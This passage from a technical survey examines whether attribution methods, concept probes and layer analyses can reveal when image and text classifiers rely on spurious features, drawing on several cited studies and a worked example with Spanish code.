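Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the classifier's answer, usually as a heat map. Lee and colleagues applied one such method, Grad-CAM, to two heads that DivDis had trained on the images combining a digit with a photograph of a vehicle. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in one of the network's layers by how strongly the class score depends on it, then adds the maps together. For a randomly chosen training image, both heads gave the same label, but one heat map highlighted the digit and the other highlighted the photograph. Someone who knows that the photograph is the intended concept could choose the right head from this image alone.

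Two classifiers that assign an image the same probability can still produce different heat maps for it, because a heat map depends on more than that probability. The simplest attribution methods use the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If two classifiers agree on an image and on every slightly altered version of it, their gradients are equal. Gradients can therefore distinguish two perfectly confounded concepts only because some of the altered images lie outside the training distribution, which makes the method a kind of conflict test on a very small scale. Grad-CAM also uses the network's internal activations, which can differ even between networks that give the same output for every possible input. A difference between two Grad-CAM maps therefore doesn't prove that the networks will behave differently.

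The DivDis comparison was an easy case because the digit and the photograph occupied separate parts of the image, and the training method had already used unlabelled conflict images to make the heads differ. In a Spanish program, the evidence for the two concepts overlaps. If a heat map highlighted a line containing both a Spanish variable name and a bracket, it would not show which of them mattered. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing the maps automatically with existing object outlines, but nobody could draw a useful outline around the language of a text.

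### Explanations for people who don't know about the shortcut

A team usually has one classifier and no list of the spurious signals it might rely on. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help in that situation. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background accompanied one class. They counted a network as reliant on a signal if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were all below 0.1. They computed these scores from conflict inputs and used them to judge whether the explanations were correct.

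When given hand X-rays containing the tag, the network that relied on the tag produced heat maps with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, depending on the attribution method. On this scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. So the methods did find a visible signal when the tester supplied images containing it. But maps from the normal network, which ignored the tag, still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the same ideal map, so a highlighted tag could easily be a false alarm. No method reliably indicated reliance on background blur.

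They tested whether the maps could reveal an unsuspected shortcut by comparing the two networks' maps on images without the tag, and concluded that the maps could not. Their results support this less clearly than their text suggests. The similarity was below 0.4 for three of the four attribution methods, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. However, a team with only one network cannot make that comparison, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight the tag.

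Their experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, is better evidence. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. Only some had been told about possible spurious signals. The explanations came from SmoothGrad, which produces heat maps; TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on concepts the user has chosen; and influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

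| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Reliant network, not told | Reliant network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the possible signals and used TCAV rejected the reliant network. Among people who had not been told about the signals, seeing any explanation lowered the reliant network's rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and influence functions lowered the normal network's rating just as much.

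TCAV can be confounded too. It represents a concept as a direction in the network's activations, which it learns from examples with and without the concept. If a team used its Spanish programs and English essays as the examples for "code", the direction would mix code with language. *Probing the Probes* found that ordinary concept probes often rely on such accompanying features. To learn a direction for code alone, the team would need English programs or Spanish prose, and it could use those to test the classifier directly.

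The response to Adebayo and colleagues has been mixed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on that task. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the case against heat maps. It used three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

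The AUROC of networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class, which shows that they had used it. But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark whichever version a network had been trained on, even one without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance the methods gave to that area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3 per cent. The heat maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

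Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps depend more on how prominent a feature is in the test image than on anything the network has learned. Their networks relied only partly on the watermark, and a network that relied on it completely might have produced more distinctive maps. The study also did not test Grad-CAM. Comparing two heads on the same image, as in the DivDis example, partly avoids the problem of prominence, because the digit is equally prominent for both heads.

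Comparing networks can make attribution more informative. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras, each with a watermark in a different proportion of the training images. It divided each picture into named segments and ranked them by importance. With watermarks in 25 per cent of the images, the watermark's average rank was about 2.3, although accuracy on clean and watermarked test pictures differed by only 3.6 percentage points. Attribution therefore showed the watermark's influence at a lower proportion than accuracy did, but someone had already listed the watermark as a segment and put it on the test pictures.

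*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) likewise detects reliance on a planted patch by adding the patch to test pictures of ships. A network that has learned the shortcut classifies these ships as dogs. The errors alone reveal the shortcut, and a heat map shows where in the picture the evidence lies.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides all images into the same blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of three models. The result is a judgement about the whole data set rather than individual images. But *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* warns that combining maps across a data set can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. Such methods would therefore work better for a watermark in a fixed corner than for a chest drain, whose position varies.

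### Looking for a shortcut in particular layers

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that networks don't store shortcuts in one particular layer, so an evaluator can't examine one layer and ignore the rest. The researchers divided four kinds of image network into six blocks of layers each and trained them on clean data, where the spurious feature did not predict the label, and on skewed data, where it almost always did. They also trained hybrids, in which some blocks learned from clean images while the others learned from skewed versions of the same images.

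Take a hybrid with clean early blocks and skewed later ones. On clean test images, the extra errors of the skewed network split into two parts:

$$\mathrm{er}_{\text{skewed}}-\mathrm{er}_{\text{clean}}=\bigl(\mathrm{er}_{\text{skewed}}-\mathrm{er}_{\text{hybrid}}\bigr)+\bigl(\mathrm{er}_{\text{hybrid}}-\mathrm{er}_{\text{clean}}\bigr).$$

If the error rates are 40 per cent for the skewed network, 18 for the hybrid and 10 for the clean network, the shortcut adds 30 percentage points of error. Of these, 22 come from early blocks that encode the spurious feature and make it easy for later blocks to use. The other 8 come from later blocks that underuse the intended feature even when the early blocks are clean. A second hybrid, with skewed early blocks and clean later ones, measures how much information about the intended feature the early blocks have lost.

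No single block accounted for the whole effect in any of the experiments. Early layers mostly contributed by encoding the spurious feature, and later ones by losing information about the intended one. The pattern also varied widely between data sets and network designs, so an evaluator couldn't assume that findings from one network applied to another.

The method locates a known shortcut and requires clean data for both training and testing. In clean data the two features vary independently, so conflict inputs are common. A team with such data could run its classifier on the conflict inputs to see which concept it followed, or train a new classifier on the clean data. Tsoy and Konstantinov wanted to understand how shortcuts form and which layers to change, and their study is more useful for that than for an evaluator who has one classifier and only confounded data.

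### Naming the concept during training

A labelled example of Spanish code doesn't show whether the label refers to the Spanish or the code, but an instruction can specify which. The feature-strength study tested this by adding a description of one of the two concepts to the prompt during training. For the use of numbers, the instruction was to classify each passage by how many specific figures it contained and to ignore everything else. For both concepts in every pair, the study compared the resulting classifier with one trained on a neutral prompt of the same form.

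Naming a concept moved fine-tuned models towards it in the large majority of cases, including most of those where the models had favored the other concept. Naming some of the strongest features moved models away from them, probably because those features had little room to gain. In a larger, 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked even for lying, otherwise among the weakest features.

Naming the concept in an instruction barely changed the probes' results. The instruction came before the passage, so the model could take it into account while reading, but its average activations over the passage hardly changed. Naming the concept changed a fine-tuned model's answer without much changing how it represented the passage, and a probe of this type uses only that representation. A developer who wants to use the concept's name to influence which concept a classifier adopts therefore has a reason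 to prefer fine-tuning.

Moving a classifier towards a concept may still leave it following the other one. Suppose language leads code by 12 nats and the instruction shifts the result 5 nats towards code. The classifier still follows language by 7 nats, so its confidence in the wrong answer to an English program is above 0.999. Its in-distribution scores would be the same if the instruction had worked completely, provided the confidence map was the same.

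The instruction gives the evaluator a better initial guess. If similar instructions have produced code-based classifiers 60 per cent of the time, the evaluator can start with a 60 per cent probability that this one is code-based, but held-out passages from the training distribution won't raise that figure. Developers can also influence which concept the classifier adopts by adding labelled conflict inputs to the training data. The study found that the number of these inputs mattered, not their share of the data. A team with only a few should keep some out of training to check which concept the finished classifier follows.
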